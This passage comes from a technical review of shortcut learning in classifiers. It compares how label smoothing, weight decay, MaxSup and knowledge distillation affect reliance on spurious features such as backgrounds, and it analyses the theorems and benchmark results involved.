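The main theorems concern logistic regression with two classes, coded as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The model assigns probability $\sigma(m)$ to the true class of an input $x$, where $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$ is the margin, $w$ is the weight vector and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The input has low-variance features, which hardly change within a class, like a fixed background, and high-variance features, which change a lot from one example to the next, like an object that appears in many sizes and poses.

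The data model does not specify which group is the shortcut. When a stop sign is photographed on many different streets, the sign itself is the low-variance feature, so a preference for low variance would help.

Chidambaram and Ge illustrate the theorems with two inputs. In the positive class, the first is spread evenly between 1 and 10 and the second is always 0.1. In the negative class, both have the opposite sign. The first input can represent the bird and the second the background. Either input alone separates the classes perfectly. The bird signal is at least ten times as strong, but it varies within each class, while the background signal is constant.

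### Why smoothing favours the constant feature

With two classes, the smoothed loss of an example depends only on its margin:

$$\ell(m) = -\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\log\sigma(-m).$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of $m = 2.94$, where it equals 0.199. A model that uses only the background has this margin on every example when the background's weight is 29.4. If a model uses only the bird, its margins vary by a factor of ten. Its lowest average loss is 0.253, at a weight of about 0.55, which gives margins between 0.55 and 5.5. Adding the bird to the background model at this optimum raises the loss, because any weight on the bird makes the margins vary again. The smoothed loss is therefore lowest when the bird's weight is zero.

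The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and have mean zero, that the low-variance inputs differ on average between the classes, and that the high-variance inputs vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Then, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the weight that every minimiser of the smoothed loss puts on the high-variance inputs approaches zero as the low-variance inputs become constant within each class. The main statement also assumes that the two classes are equally common, but Chidambaram and Ge note that a version based on within-class variance removes this condition.

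Very large weights make the smoothed loss very large, so the proof only has to consider weights up to some size. With bounded inputs, the margins then stay within a fixed range, where the curvature of the loss is at least some positive constant (strong convexity). By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin. Because of strong convexity, the difference is at least a positive constant times the variance of the margins.

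A model that uses only the low-variance inputs can set its average margin exactly at the optimum. Its loss then exceeds the minimum by at most a constant multiple of those inputs' variance, so the excess goes to zero as the variance does. Any model with a fixed amount of weight on the high-variance inputs has margins that still vary, so its excess loss stays above some positive number. Once the low-variance inputs are close enough to constant, a model with that much weight on the high-variance inputs cannot minimise the loss.

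The theorem states that the remaining weight shrinks in proportion to the variance of the low-variance inputs. The proof shows only that it shrinks in proportion to the square root of that variance, which is slower, but the weight still goes to zero.

Whether the data are bounded matters for this argument. Chidambaram and Ge point out that, in earlier work, training with and without Mixup gave the same classifier on some Gaussian data, which are unbounded. Mixup is a related way of softening labels that trains a model on blends of two examples, with a target that blends their labels in the same proportion. They prove the same result for Mixup as for label smoothing, using a similar argument for each blending proportion.

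### Weight decay prefers the stronger feature

Chidambaram and Ge compare smoothing with weight decay, which keeps hard labels but adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. For weight decay, they assume instead that for any direction in the low-variance inputs, some direction in the high-variance inputs gives every example a larger margin with the same total weight. They call this assumption strong, but it holds in the example with two inputs because the bird signal is always at least 1 and the background signal is 0.1.

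Under this assumption, at least half of the squared weight lies on the high-variance inputs. If more than half lay on the low-variance inputs, moving some of it to the high-variance ones would raise every margin without raising the penalty, so the model could not have been optimal. The same bound holds without weight decay for the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on hard labels approaches the direction of this solution when a linear model can separate the data.

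In the example, the max-margin weights are 0.99 on the bird and 0.099 on the background, so the bird has 99% of the squared weight. But the background is faint, and if its value were 10 instead of 0.1, the max-margin solution would put 99% of the squared weight on the background. Smoothing would still rely on the background, with a weight of 0.294 instead of 29.4. Weight decay thus favours a strong signal and smoothing favours a constant one, regardless of which signal is the core feature.

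### What carries over to neural networks

For more general models, Chidambaram and Ge prove a bound on the outputs. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities that a model gives to the classes, $\pi_y$ the share of examples in class $y$, and $L_{\min}$ the lowest possible smoothed loss. Then for some positive constant $C$,

$$L \;\ge\; L_{\min} + C\sum_y \pi_y\,\mathrm{Var}(p \mid y).$$

A model whose predictions vary within a class therefore cannot reach the minimum. The bound applies to any model and any number of classes. Its proof again uses strong convexity and Jensen's inequality, applied to each class separately.

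This bound is much weaker than the theorem for linear models because it does not restrict which features the network uses. A deep network can turn a varying input into a constant output. If a network detects birds perfectly and gives every waterbird the same score, its output has no variance among waterbirds, however different the birds look. It would satisfy the bound just as well as a network that relies only on the water.

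The bound also does not distinguish smoothing from ordinary training, because the same proof works for smoothed and hard labels. In both cases, an example's loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and prediction, which is at least half the squared distance between them (Pinsker's inequality). All examples of a class share a target, and the average squared distance of their predictions from it is at least the variance of those predictions, so the bound holds with $C = 1/2$. The two losses respond differently to variation in the logits, because only the smoothed loss rises again when a margin is too large.

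Chidambaram and Ge also measured output variance in residual networks of three sizes, trained with weight decay on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both with and without smoothing. Smoothing lowered the output variance in all six comparisons and the test error in five. In the sixth, the largest network on CIFAR-10, the error rose slightly, from 6.87% to 6.90%, while the variance fell from 0.110 to 0.088. They argue that fewer mistakes can't fully explain the lower variance. But part of the drop follows directly from the changed targets, because smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ narrows the gap between the highest and lowest targets by a tenth, which alone would reduce the variance by about a fifth.

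They interpret the lower test errors as a sign that standard benchmarks contain low-variance features that generalise well. The words "better" and "worse" in their title refer to these benchmark results and the shortcut experiments, respectively.

### The planted pixel

Chidambaram and Ge first checked the theorem on synthetic data with ten inputs. Five were fixed at 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class, and the other five ranged in magnitude from 1 to 100 and took the sign of the class. Once $\alpha$ was above zero, logistic regression put almost no weight on the five varying inputs, whereas with weight decay it always put some weight on them. Adding a little noise to the fixed inputs did not change these results.

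The first image experiment used one pair of classes from CIFAR-10 (airplanes and automobiles) and one pair from CIFAR-100 (apples and aquarium fish). In every training image, the red value of the top left pixel was replaced with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The test images were left unchanged, so a model that had learned only the pixel would fail on them. Logistic regression was trained with 20 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.75, 20 strengths of weight decay from 0 to 0.1 and 20 settings of Mixup, with five runs for each.

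Test error was high for every setting of label smoothing and Mixup, and significantly lower for every positive strength of weight decay. Chidambaram and Ge compared the weight on the planted pixel with the weight on the rest of the image and concluded that the smoothed models had learned to use only the pixel.

The result is weaker evidence against smoothing than it looks, because the error was also high at $\alpha = 0$, which is ordinary training on hard labels. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay helped and smoothing did not, but it does not show that smoothing made a hard-label model worse. The max-margin result does not guarantee that hard labels alone would have worked. Gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution slowly, and the result requires a direction in the rest of the image that outperforms the pixel on every training example, which real photographs may not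 provide.

The test is also unusually sensitive to the pixel. Chidambaram and Ge scaled each colour channel to a variance of one, so an ordinary red value in a test image is roughly ten times as large as the planted value. A weight of 29.4 on the pixel adds 2.94 to the margin during training but can shift the score by about 29 in either direction at test time. That much noise could make even a model that used the rest of the image well fail. Weight decay may help simply by keeping this weight small.

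They report the same outcome with planted values as small as 0.00001. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a model would need a weight of nearly 300,000 to solve the training set through a pixel that faint. The CIFAR-10 models were trained with Adam for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.005. Each step moves a weight by at most about 0.005, so a weight could move by only about 10 in total. The high error at this setting therefore cannot come from a model that separated the training images by the pixel alone. A weight of 10 would contribute almost nothing in training but would still add a great deal of noise at test time.

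### Digits on coloured backgrounds

The second experiment uses a more realistic shortcut and a neural network. Chidambaram and Ge gave each of the ten digit classes in MNIST its own background colour, then permuted the colours among the classes in the test set, so a colour that went with one digit in training could go with a different digit at test time. The colours were nearly black, with values of at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people can hardly tell them apart. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on these images for 20 epochs, using the same ranges of smoothing, Mixup and weight decay as in the first experiment.

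Again, every setting of smoothing and Mixup gave high test error, including the setting without smoothing, and every positive strength of weight decay gave significantly lower error. The background colour here never changes within a class, but the pixels that show it do, because each handwritten digit covers a different part of the image. The preference for a low-variance shortcut therefore does not seem to require fixed inputs.

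The comparison depends on the dark colours. Chidambaram and Ge explain that smoothing and Mixup also fail with bright colours, but that weight decay succeeds only if the digit is a stronger signal than the background. Similarly, in the two-input example, strengthening the background reversed which input the max-margin solution weighted more heavily. A beach background is rarely fainter than the bird in front of it, so weight decay's success on shaded digits gives little reason to expect the same on Waterbirds.

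In both image experiments, the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training, so no training image shows that the digit matters more than the colour. This extreme case is also hard for ordinary training. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023), ordinary training on Waterbirds reaches a worst-group accuracy of 71.3% when 95% of the birds have a matching background, but only 30.3% when all of them do. Even a few shortcut-conflicting examples can make a large difference, but the theorem gives little information about their effect because it describes the limit as the shortcut approaches a constant within each class.

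The experiments also used small models and varied smoothing and weight decay separately, although engineers usually combine them. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge the small scale of their tests and say that their results for general models do not describe how training proceeds. Their work establishes that uniform smoothing can lead a classifier to rely on a shortcut over a core feature, but not how often this happens in networks of practical size.

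### Correct and incorrect predictions

A second argument against uniform smoothing concerns the examples that a model gets wrong. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, split the effect of smoothing into two parts, depending on which logits are above the true one. Since $\log p_k$ is $z_k$ minus a term that is the same for every class, subtracting the hard-label loss from the smoothed loss gives

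$$H(q',p) - H(q,p) = \sum_k (q_k - q'_k)\,z_k = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_k (z_y - z_k)$$

$$= \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k<z_y}(z_y - z_k)}_{\text{restrains confidence}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k>z_y}(z_y - z_k)}_{\text{``error amplification''}}.$$

The first sum is positive and grows as the true logit moves further above the others, so it discourages overconfidence. The second sum appears only when the model misclassifies the example. It is negative and becomes more negative as the wrong logit moves further above the true one, so it rewards the model for being more confidently wrong.

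The smoothed loss still includes the hard-label loss, which opposes error amplification and is normally much stronger. The name "error amplification" is therefore misleading if it suggests that smoothing trains a model to make mistakes. Suppose a three-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.2, a wrong class 0.7 and the remaining class 0.1. The table shows the gradient on each logit with $\alpha = 0.1$. Training raises logits with negative gradients and lowers those with positive gradients.

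| Loss | True class | Favoured wrong class | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing | −0.73 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| MaxSup | −0.83 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Smoothing still corrects the mistake, but about 8% less strongly on the true logit. Zhou and colleagues' alternative, MaxSup, replaces the true logit in the smoothing term with the largest logit, so the added loss becomes $\alpha\,(z_{\max} - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average logit. On correctly classified examples, MaxSup is identical to label smoothing. On misclassified examples, it pushes down the largest logit, which belongs to a wrong class, and so corrects the mistake more strongly than hard labels do.

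In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) report a related asymmetry, in which smoothing suppresses the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. This makes confidence a worse guide to which predictions to reject, an effect they observed consistently across a range of large-scale tasks and network architectures.

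To see which part of smoothing improves accuracy, Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small, a transformer for images, on ImageNet with different terms added to the hard-label loss:

| Added term | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.21 |
| Full label smoothing | 75.91 |
| First part only | 75.98 |
| Second part only | 73.63 |
| MaxSup | 76.12 |

The second part lowers accuracy when used alone, but that test overstates its effect in ordinary smoothing. Zhou and colleagues divided it by the number of logits above the true one instead of by $K$. If only one wrong logit out of 1,000 exceeds the true one, the term is 1,000 times as strong in this test as in label smoothing. Removing it from ordinary smoothing raised accuracy by only 0.07 points, less than the standard deviations between runs that they report elsewhere for this network (0.12 to 0.26 points). MaxSup outperformed smoothing by a clearer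 margin in repeated runs of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 77.69% accuracy against 76.91%.

They also measured the average distance between ResNet-50's internal representations of images of the same class. On the ImageNet validation set, it was 0.331 with hard labels, 0.254 with smoothing and 0.300 with MaxSup. A linear classifier trained to identify bird species reached 64.5% accuracy using features from the smoothed network, compared with 70.2% using features from the hard-label network and 67.3% using those from the MaxSup network. Smoothing thus seems to discard detail that another task might need, while MaxSup keeps some of it.

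None of these figures measures reliance on a shortcut. The closest evidence is a set of heat maps showing which image regions most influence DeiT-Small's predictions. In several examples, the map for the smoothed network highlights something other than the animal, such as a pole beside a bird, while the map for the MaxSup network highlights more of the animal. There are too few examples to tell how common this is. MaxSup had no advantage on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. Its error rate was 36.2%, compared with 35.9% for smoothing and 35.4% for hard labels.

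### What this could mean for shortcut-conflicting examples

If a network has learned to follow the background, the examples it misclassifies are mostly shortcut-conflicting ones, such as the gull in the bamboo forest. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) explains that when a network predicts from a shortcut, the gradients from correctly classified shortcut-aligned examples vanish as their margins grow. The misclassified examples then provide most of the remaining signal, which makes them important for unlearning the shortcut. Since smoothing weakens the correction on misclassified examples, it could plausibly make a shortcut harder to unlearn. This is an inference from the decomposition, and Zhou and colleagues did not test their models on shortcut-conflicting examples.

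A calculation suggests that the effect would be modest. Suppose 95% of the training birds have a matching background and a model has so far learned only from the background. With hard labels, the model fits best when it gives the class indicated by the background a probability of 0.95. If the bird is then added as a feature coded +1 or −1, the first gradient on its weight is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the best background-only model gives that class a probability of 0.905, and the gradient on the bird's weight is $0.95 \times 0.045 + 0.05 \times 0.855 = 0.0855$, which is 10% smaller.

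Smoothing reduces this gradient by a tenth, and the reduction is proportional to $\alpha$. The network would still start to learn the bird, but a little more slowly. Smoothing also weakens the gradients from shortcut-aligned examples, and by a much larger proportion. If the model gives the true class 0.9 on an aligned image and 0.1 on a conflicting one, smoothing halves the gradient on the aligned image, from 0.10 to 0.05, but reduces the gradient on the conflicting image only from 0.90 to 0.85. The weaker correction of errors therefore doesn't by itself show that smoothing strengthens a shortcut overall.

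### Why the theorem does not cover targeted softening

Defenders of confidence regularisation can accept Chidambaram and Ge's theorem and keep their view. The proof depends on every example of a class having the same target, so that a feature that is constant within the class can produce the best margin for all of them. Targeted softening gives examples of the same class different targets. If the gull over the sea has a target of 0.6 and the gull in the bamboo forest has a target of 1, a model that gives both the same margin no longer minimises the loss. The background alone cannot produce the right predictions either, because it points to the wrong class for the gull in the bamboo.

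But this reply applies only if the training set contains shortcut-conflicting examples, and the training sets in the two image experiments have none. A biased model given only the planted pixel or the background colour could classify every training image correctly. Every bias weight would then be close to 1, and confidence regularisation would leave the student with almost nothing to learn from.

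## The view that a student inherits or amplifies its teacher's shortcuts

A debiased teacher (one trained to avoid the shortcut) may not stop a student from learning a shortcut that solves every training example. The teacher's soft labels are based on the bird and not the background, but the student learns only to reproduce those labels on the transfer data, the examples used for distillation. If bird and background agree on nearly all of those examples, the student can reproduce most of the teacher's outputs from the background alone. A teacher that relies on the background passes on its errors more directly, through its soft labels.

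The outcome therefore depends on the transfer data as well as on the teacher. The experiments below cover biased teachers, debiased teachers with biased transfer data, and debiased teachers with balanced transfer data, in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

### Matching the teacher with the wrong feature

Take a teacher that looks only at the bird and always gives the right class a probability of 0.95. A student that sees only the background can do no better than output the teacher's average prediction for each background. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence that remains is the student's only incentive to learn the bird:

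| Transfer images with a matching background | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining divergence | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 |

A student that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 starts with a distillation loss of 0.49. If 95% of the backgrounds match the class, as in Waterbirds, the student can remove about three quarters of that loss by using the background alone. If all of them match, it can remove the whole loss this way and has nothing left to learn, even though the teacher never used the background.

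This example is too pessimistic in one respect. A real teacher gives 0.99 to a clear photograph of a gull and 0.8 to a blurred one, and a student that uses only the water can't reproduce that difference. Training can therefore still give the student some incentive to use the bird, even when every background matches.

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested the mechanism on strings of bits. In the hard task, control bits select part of the string, and the label depends on whether that part contains an odd or even number of 1s. The shortcut is whether a few separate bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The teacher learned the hard task alone, and the researchers varied how often the shortcut also gave the right label in the transfer data. Students learned the hard task at every setting except 100%, but they needed more training steps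 as the shortcut became more reliable. A few examples that conflict with the shortcut are thus enough in principle for a student to learn the hard task, but if training lasts a fixed number of steps, it may end before those examples have had much effect.

In their image experiments, a student could even acquire a shortcut its teacher never had. Each image combined a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of clothing and a box of random pixels whose position could indicate the class. If the teacher had learned to classify by the box's position, and the clothing correlated with that position in the transfer data, the student could learn to classify by the clothing. When the box's position indicated the class in both the teacher's training data and the transfer data, the student reached almost 100% accuracy using the box and, like its teacher, ignored the two pictures.

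### Biased teachers

Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, trained large networks on hard labels in the usual way and distilled the average output of ten of them into a smaller network. For images, the teachers were ResNet-50s and the student was a ResNet-18. For CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, the teachers were BERT models and the student was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The shortcut in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs, at a temperature of 4.

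| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, hard labels | 65.6 | 37.5 | 75.9 |
| Small network, hard labels | 54.1 | 32.3 | 75.5 |
| Small network, distilled from ten large ones | 46.4 | 28.8 | 74.7 |

On both image tasks, the distilled student did worse than its teachers and worse than the same small network trained without a teacher. The soft labels amplified the shortcut. Averaging over several models does not by itself explain this, because a vote among small networks trained on hard labels reached 59.3% on Waterbirds and 37.2% on CelebA. The difference on CivilComments is within the variation between runs.

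When the student was also a ResNet-50, it inherited the shortcut but did not make it much worse. Its worst-group accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 35.3% on CelebA, each about two points below that of a ResNet-50 trained on hard labels, which is within the variation between runs. Kenfack and colleagues conclude that the smaller student's limited capacity contributes to the amplification.

### Debiased teachers with biased transfer data

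Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, started from much better teachers. They trained ResNet-50 and BERT with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group. They then distilled these teachers into ResNet-18 and DistilBERT on the original biased training sets, again at a temperature of 4. The shortcut they measured on MNLI is negation, not word overlap. Of the pairs that contain a word such as "never", 76.2% are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the others.

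| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student, hard labels only | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, hard labels and teacher ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Student, teacher only ($\lambda = 1$) | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Student, debiased with group DRO, no teacher | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |

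The most striking result is the fall in worst-group accuracy on MNLI, from 78.8% in the teacher to 46.2% in the student, but reliance on negation accounts for only part of it. The student also learned the task badly overall, with an average accuracy of 57.5% compared with the teacher's 80.3%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy better indicates the shortcut's effect, and it grew from 1.5 points in the teacher to 11.3 in the student. The student's size does not explain its poor accuracy, since Lee and Lee later brought the same DistilBERT to an average of 74.8% with a different distillation method.

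The two middle rows are more relevant to soft labels. Removing the hard labels from the loss raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 22 points across all four datasets, probably because a larger gap between logits always lowers the loss on hard labels but not on the teacher's softened outputs. A debiased teacher's soft labels therefore make the student rely much less on the shortcut than hard labels do, though its worst-group accuracy is still lower than the teacher's.

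Kenfack and colleagues found a similar pattern with debiased teachers. They retrained only the last layer of each ResNet-50 teacher on a small group-balanced set, which raised worst-group accuracy to 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.1% on CelebA. ResNet-18 students distilled from ten such teachers reached 82.9% and 83.4%. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-18 without a teacher gave 86.7% and 88.9%. Students with the same architecture as the teachers nearly matched them, at 90.2% and 88.3%.

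Someone who needs a small debiased model can therefore distil a large one or debias the small one from scratch. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri compared the two routes in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), testing eight debiasing methods on language and image networks in five sizes. On language tasks, scores on out-of-distribution tests such as HANS and PAWS differed by no more than about a point, while distillation improved scores on the original task. On Waterbirds and CelebA, debiasing from scratch gave higher worst-group accuracy in 13 of 15 pairings of teacher and student size, by about 2 points on average and 7.5 at most. The distilled students kept the debiasing loss during distillation, and the researchers suggest that the two objectives may interfere with each other. Larger teachers did not reliably produce more robust students, and students close to their teacher in size learned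 best.

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, varied the shortcut's strength. Their teachers were networks trained on all of ImageNet, and the students had to learn only five kinds of wading bird. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some transfer images, with a different digit for each species. They pasted randomly chosen digits into the same share of test images.

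| Teacher and student | Teacher | No digits | Digits on half | Digits on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → smaller ResNet-18 | 97–98 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| WideResNet-101 → MobileNetV4 | 98 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |

These are accuracies in per cent for students that matched only the teacher's outputs, and guessing would give 20%. The teachers ignored the digits almost completely, but the students did not, even though the researchers chose the training settings on validation images with random digits, which favours robust students. When only half the images had digits, no example contradicted the shortcut, but the images without digits were enough to prevent the collapse.

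But a student can largely avoid a shortcut in its own training data if its teacher was trained without it. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, gave every MNIST digit in the training set a colour that identified its class. A ResNet-18 trained on hard labels correctly classified 16.9% of digits in unseen colours. The same network reached 92.6% when it was trained to match the outputs of a teacher trained on randomly coloured digits. When the test digits had colours that belonged to other classes in training, accuracy was 0.2% with hard labels and 87.3% with distillation. Colour matched class in every one of the student's training images, so the student can only have learned from the soft labels that colour was unreliable.

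Graded differences in a teacher's probabilities could explain why these results differ. A teacher may give a sloppy 3 a noticeable probability of being an 8, which the colour red cannot predict, so the student has to use the shape. In the bit-string task, every string is either odd or even, so a good teacher's outputs contain no such gradation. The wading-bird students may have had too few images to benefit, with at most about 1,300 photographs per class against roughly 6,000 digits per class in MNIST. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the teacher's outputs alone. The digit result is also sensitive to the learning rate. According to Bassi and colleagues, a lower rate would widen the gap between familiar and swapped colours from 12.7 to 37.5 points, and an engineer without unbiased validation data would not know which rate to prefer.

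### Balanced transfer data

In the experiments of Chormai and colleagues, students trained on data without digits reached 90% to 92%, about 7 or 8 points below their teachers. Compressing a debiased teacher with clean transfer data therefore still loses some performance, but far less than when the data contain a strong shortcut. Better data was also the most effective of the three remedies that Cheng and colleagues tested. They used datasets with groups of equal size for images, and a generated dataset filtered to remove spurious correlations for text. The average out-of-distribution difference between teacher and student fell from 7.3 to 5.4 points. They also report how much the gap between in-domain and out-of-distribution performance changed, but those figures do not follow from their other averages, so the direct comparison between teacher and student is safer.

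Clean data from another source helps less consistently. Lee and Lee replaced the biased transfer images with ImageNet photographs, which need no labels because the student only matches the teacher. With the matching method unchanged, accuracy on the weakest Waterbirds group rose from 71.4% to 82.1%, but on CelebA it fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. ImageNet contains many birds but was not collected to show hair colour, so the transfer images' relevance to the task probably matters as well as their balance.

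Balanced data can even be the wrong choice if the teacher is biased. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a strong pretrained student that learns from the labels of a weaker teacher, the reverse of the usual sizes. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of shortcut-conflicting examples in the teacher's training data, $\eta_u$ their share in the transfer data and $\eta_t$ their share in the test data. Both models are linear on top of fixed features. If the two models represent the shortcut in unrelated ways and there is plenty of transfer data, the part of each model's error that comes from the shortcut is

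$$\text{teacher: } c\,(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } c\,(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2,$$

with the same constant $c$ for both. This constant grows with the label noise and with the distance between the groups in the teacher's features, and shrinks as the teacher gets more labelled examples. For a balanced test set, the formulas give these errors in units of $c$:

| Conflicting examples in teacher's data | In transfer data | Teacher | Student |
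|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a biased teacher and equally biased transfer data surprisingly produce a student without the shortcut error. The teacher's estimates are most reliable at the mix of groups it was trained on, much as a fitted straight line is most accurate near the centre of its data. A student that cannot represent the teacher's version of the shortcut learns the teacher's average behaviour over the transfer data, and this average is most accurate when the transfer data has the same mix as the teacher's training data. If the student represents the shortcut in a similar way to the teacher, an extra term appears and the advantage shrinks.

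Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets, training new last layers on frozen pretrained networks. With a balanced teacher, more conflicting examples in the transfer data improved the student. With a biased teacher, students outperformed their teachers on average when the transfer data had the same imbalance. As the data became more balanced, the students became less accurate and their advantage over the unchanged teachers shrank.

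This is compatible with the amplification that Kenfack and colleagues found, because their students were weaker than their teachers. In the theory, both models can represent the correct rule exactly, and the student's features separate the core feature from the shortcut better than the teacher's do. All errors then come from having too little labelled data. The theory does not cover a small network that relies more on the easier of two features.

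### Why self-distillation could still help on HANS

In the ablation by Utama and colleagues, plain self-distillation raised HANS accuracy by about 3 points, which seems to contradict the view that students inherit shortcuts. Some of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Lee and Lee's student networks did poorly compared with a debiased teacher, but they outperformed a hard-label network of the same size on every dataset, and the HANS ablation uses this second comparison.

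However, the teacher in the HANS ablation was an ordinary biased BERT, so the closest comparison is with the biased ResNet-50 teachers and students of equal size, where distillation brought no gain. Equal size can therefore explain why the BERT student did not get worse, but not why it improved.

The data may explain the rest. Word overlap is enough to predict the label with confidence for a far smaller share of training examples in MNLI than the background is in Waterbirds. A BERT teacher therefore has to use other features on much of MNLI, and its soft labels convey what it learned from them. The settings also differ in the number of classes (three against two), the number of teachers (one against ten) and the temperature (1 against 4), and no study has changed these one at a time. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the language students' scores on out-of-distribution tests rarely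 changed by more than a point, which also makes a general benefit of 3 points unlikely.

### Copying the last layer and reweighting examples

Lee and Lee based their remedy, DeTT, on earlier findings that the last layer largely determines how much a network relies on a shortcut. The student receives a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer, and the student's other layers learn to reproduce the teacher's internal features, with a small adapter if the dimensions differ. DeTT also trains a separate network on hard labels and gives the examples that network misclassifies up to 50 times the weight, because they include most of the examples that conflict with the shortcut.

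| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| Matching outputs, reweighted | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| Copied last layer | 71.4 | 89.0 |
| Copied last layer, reweighted (DeTT) | 87.5 | 89.5 |

Copying the teacher's last layer made the student much worse on Waterbirds unless the examples were also reweighted. The frozen layer keeps the background from affecting predictions only if the student's features represent the same things as the teacher's, and a student can produce matching features from the background too. Reweighting acts directly on the transfer data, and combined with plain output matching, it nearly matched DeTT's result. On MNLI, copying the layer helped even without reweighting, scoring 64.1% compared with 51.0% for plain distillation and 70.2% for DeTT. The right weight depends on the dataset, so choosing it requires some validation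 examples with group labels.

Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, find the examples to reweight from inside the student. Their method, DEDIER, attaches a small classifier to an early layer, where easy features tend to appear first. After one epoch of ordinary training on Waterbirds, such a classifier got nearly all examples from the rarest group wrong. It made many other mistakes as well, but it was more confident in the ones caused by the shortcut. DEDIER therefore weights each misclassified example by

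$$w = e^{\,b\,m^{a}},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the early classifier's two highest probabilities and $a$ and $b$ are settings to tune. With $b = 4$, a completely confident mistake counts about 55 times as much as a correct prediction. DEDIER updates the weights after every epoch, so they follow the student's progress.

The students came close to their teachers on Waterbirds (89.8% against 91.4%) and CelebA (89.6% against 90.0%), and slightly exceeded them on CivilComments (78.3% against 76.7%) and MNLI (78.9% against 77.7%). The improvement over other methods is harder to judge. Tiwari and colleagues appear to have reused Lee and Lee's results for plain distillation, since the figures match down to the standard deviations. But for DeTT on MNLI, they give 77.9%, where Lee and Lee reported 70.2%. The higher figure reduces DEDIER's lead over DeTT on that dataset from nearly nine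 points to one.

When several teachers are available, one can reweight the teachers for each example. Kenfack and colleagues compute the gradient of the student's loss with respect to each teacher, $g_t$, and with respect to a model known to be biased, $g_b$. A teacher's weight is

$$w_t = 1 - \cos(g_t, g_b),$$

which is 0 for a teacher that pulls the student in the same direction as the biased model and 2 for one that pulls in the opposite direction. With ten debiased teachers, this raised worst-group accuracy over simple averaging from 82.9% to 87.9% on Waterbirds and from 83.4% to 91.9% on CelebA. With biased teachers only, it reached 55.0% and 37.6%. That undoes the amplification but leaves the shortcut in place, as one would expect when no teacher offers an alternative.

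### Matching more than the outputs

Reweighting cannot help if the transfer data contains no conflicting examples. The remaining option is to constrain how the student reaches its answer. Bassi and colleagues compute a heat map for each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a class score back through the network and assigns every pixel its share. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's heat maps instead of its probabilities. In their three experiments the shortcut was perfect in training, and the hardest test exchanged the shortcuts between classes:

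| Accuracy with exchanged shortcuts (%) | Coloured digits | Dogs with ties | Objects on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.2 | 62.4 | 9.8 |
| Matching outputs | 87.3 | 75.2 | 52.4 |
| Matching heat maps | 98.3 | 77.2 | 69.2 |
| Teacher | 98.7 | 96.0 | 71.4 |

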